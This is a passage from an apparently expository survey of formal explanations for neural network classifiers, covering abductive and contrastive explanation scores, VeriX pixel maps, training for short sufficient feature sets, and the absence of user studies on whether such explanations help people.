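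For the four-feature classifier at ε = 1 under ℓ∞, the scores are:

| Feature | Weight | Share of AXps | Share of CXps | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 5/12 |
| 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

The share of AXps gives features 1, 2 and 3 the same importance, although feature 1 has twice the weight of feature 3. The other two scores rank feature 1 highest. All three scores are equal for features 2 and 3, because swapping them does not change the list of explanations at this radius. At ε = 2, however, the AXps are {1,2,3} and {1,2,4}, so feature 2 is in both and feature 3 is in only one. Like an explanation, a score of this kind needs to be reported with its radius and norm.

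These scores have a clear meaning, and a feature that can never matter within the ball always gets zero. But programs can rarely compute the full list of explanations for an image decision, and a partial list may favour some pixels because of the order in which the program tested them.

*VeriX* contains an alternative that requires less computation and colours each pixel by the largest radius at which it can stay free. For a handwritten 0, Wu and colleagues reduced the radius from 100% of the pixel range to 5%, and the result roughly showed the shape of the digit. At 1%, every pixel could be free.

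Such a map is consistent only if the program keeps freed pixels free as the radius shrinks, because separate runs at different radii can disagree. In the four-feature classifier, deletion in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 frees only feature 3 at ε = 2 and only feature 1 at ε = 1, so feature 3 would seem to matter more at the smaller radius. Keeping feature 3 free as the radius shrinks is always safe, because a guarantee for a larger ball also covers a smaller one.

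### Training networks to have short explanations

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur train the network to produce a small sufficient set along with its prediction, instead of searching for one after training. An additional output selects input features. During training, the program keeps the selected features, alters the rest and runs the network again. It penalises the network for changing its prediction and for selecting too many features.

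The alterations can be random values, a fixed value such as black, or values found by an attack within a set distance of the input. The last option resembles adversarial training, except that the attack may change only the unselected features. It should therefore make the network more resistant to changes in those features, but it gives no reason to expect resistance to changes in the selected ones.

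Bassan, Eliav and Gur report that their networks predicted about as well as ordinary ones and produced explanations much faster than searching for them afterwards. However, a failed attack during training does not prove that a set is sufficient for a new input. A verifier could check the selected set with one query, which takes far less computation than running deletion from the beginning.

### Whether the explanations help people

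None of these studies tested the explanations on users. The researchers themselves judged whether an explanation "makes sense", usually by looking at a few pictures or sentences. Wu and colleagues, for example, prefer their newer explanation of a 30 mph sign because it concentrates on the number, while the older one was scattered over the background. Both are correct AXps of the same decision, so the preference is about readability.

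It is also doubtful that explanations of a poor network should be judged by how sensible they look. La Malfa and colleagues found that explanations for weaker text classifiers sometimes contained words such as "film" and "and", and took this as a sign of the classifiers' shortcomings. Leaving out those words to make the explanations look better would have hidden the problem.

Wu and colleagues name the usefulness of explanations to people as a subject for future work. An experiment could ask people to predict how a network will classify altered inputs, with and without seeing an AXp or a CXp. It could also vary the number of pixels shown, since nobody has established whether people can use a list of 177 pixels better than a list of 399.
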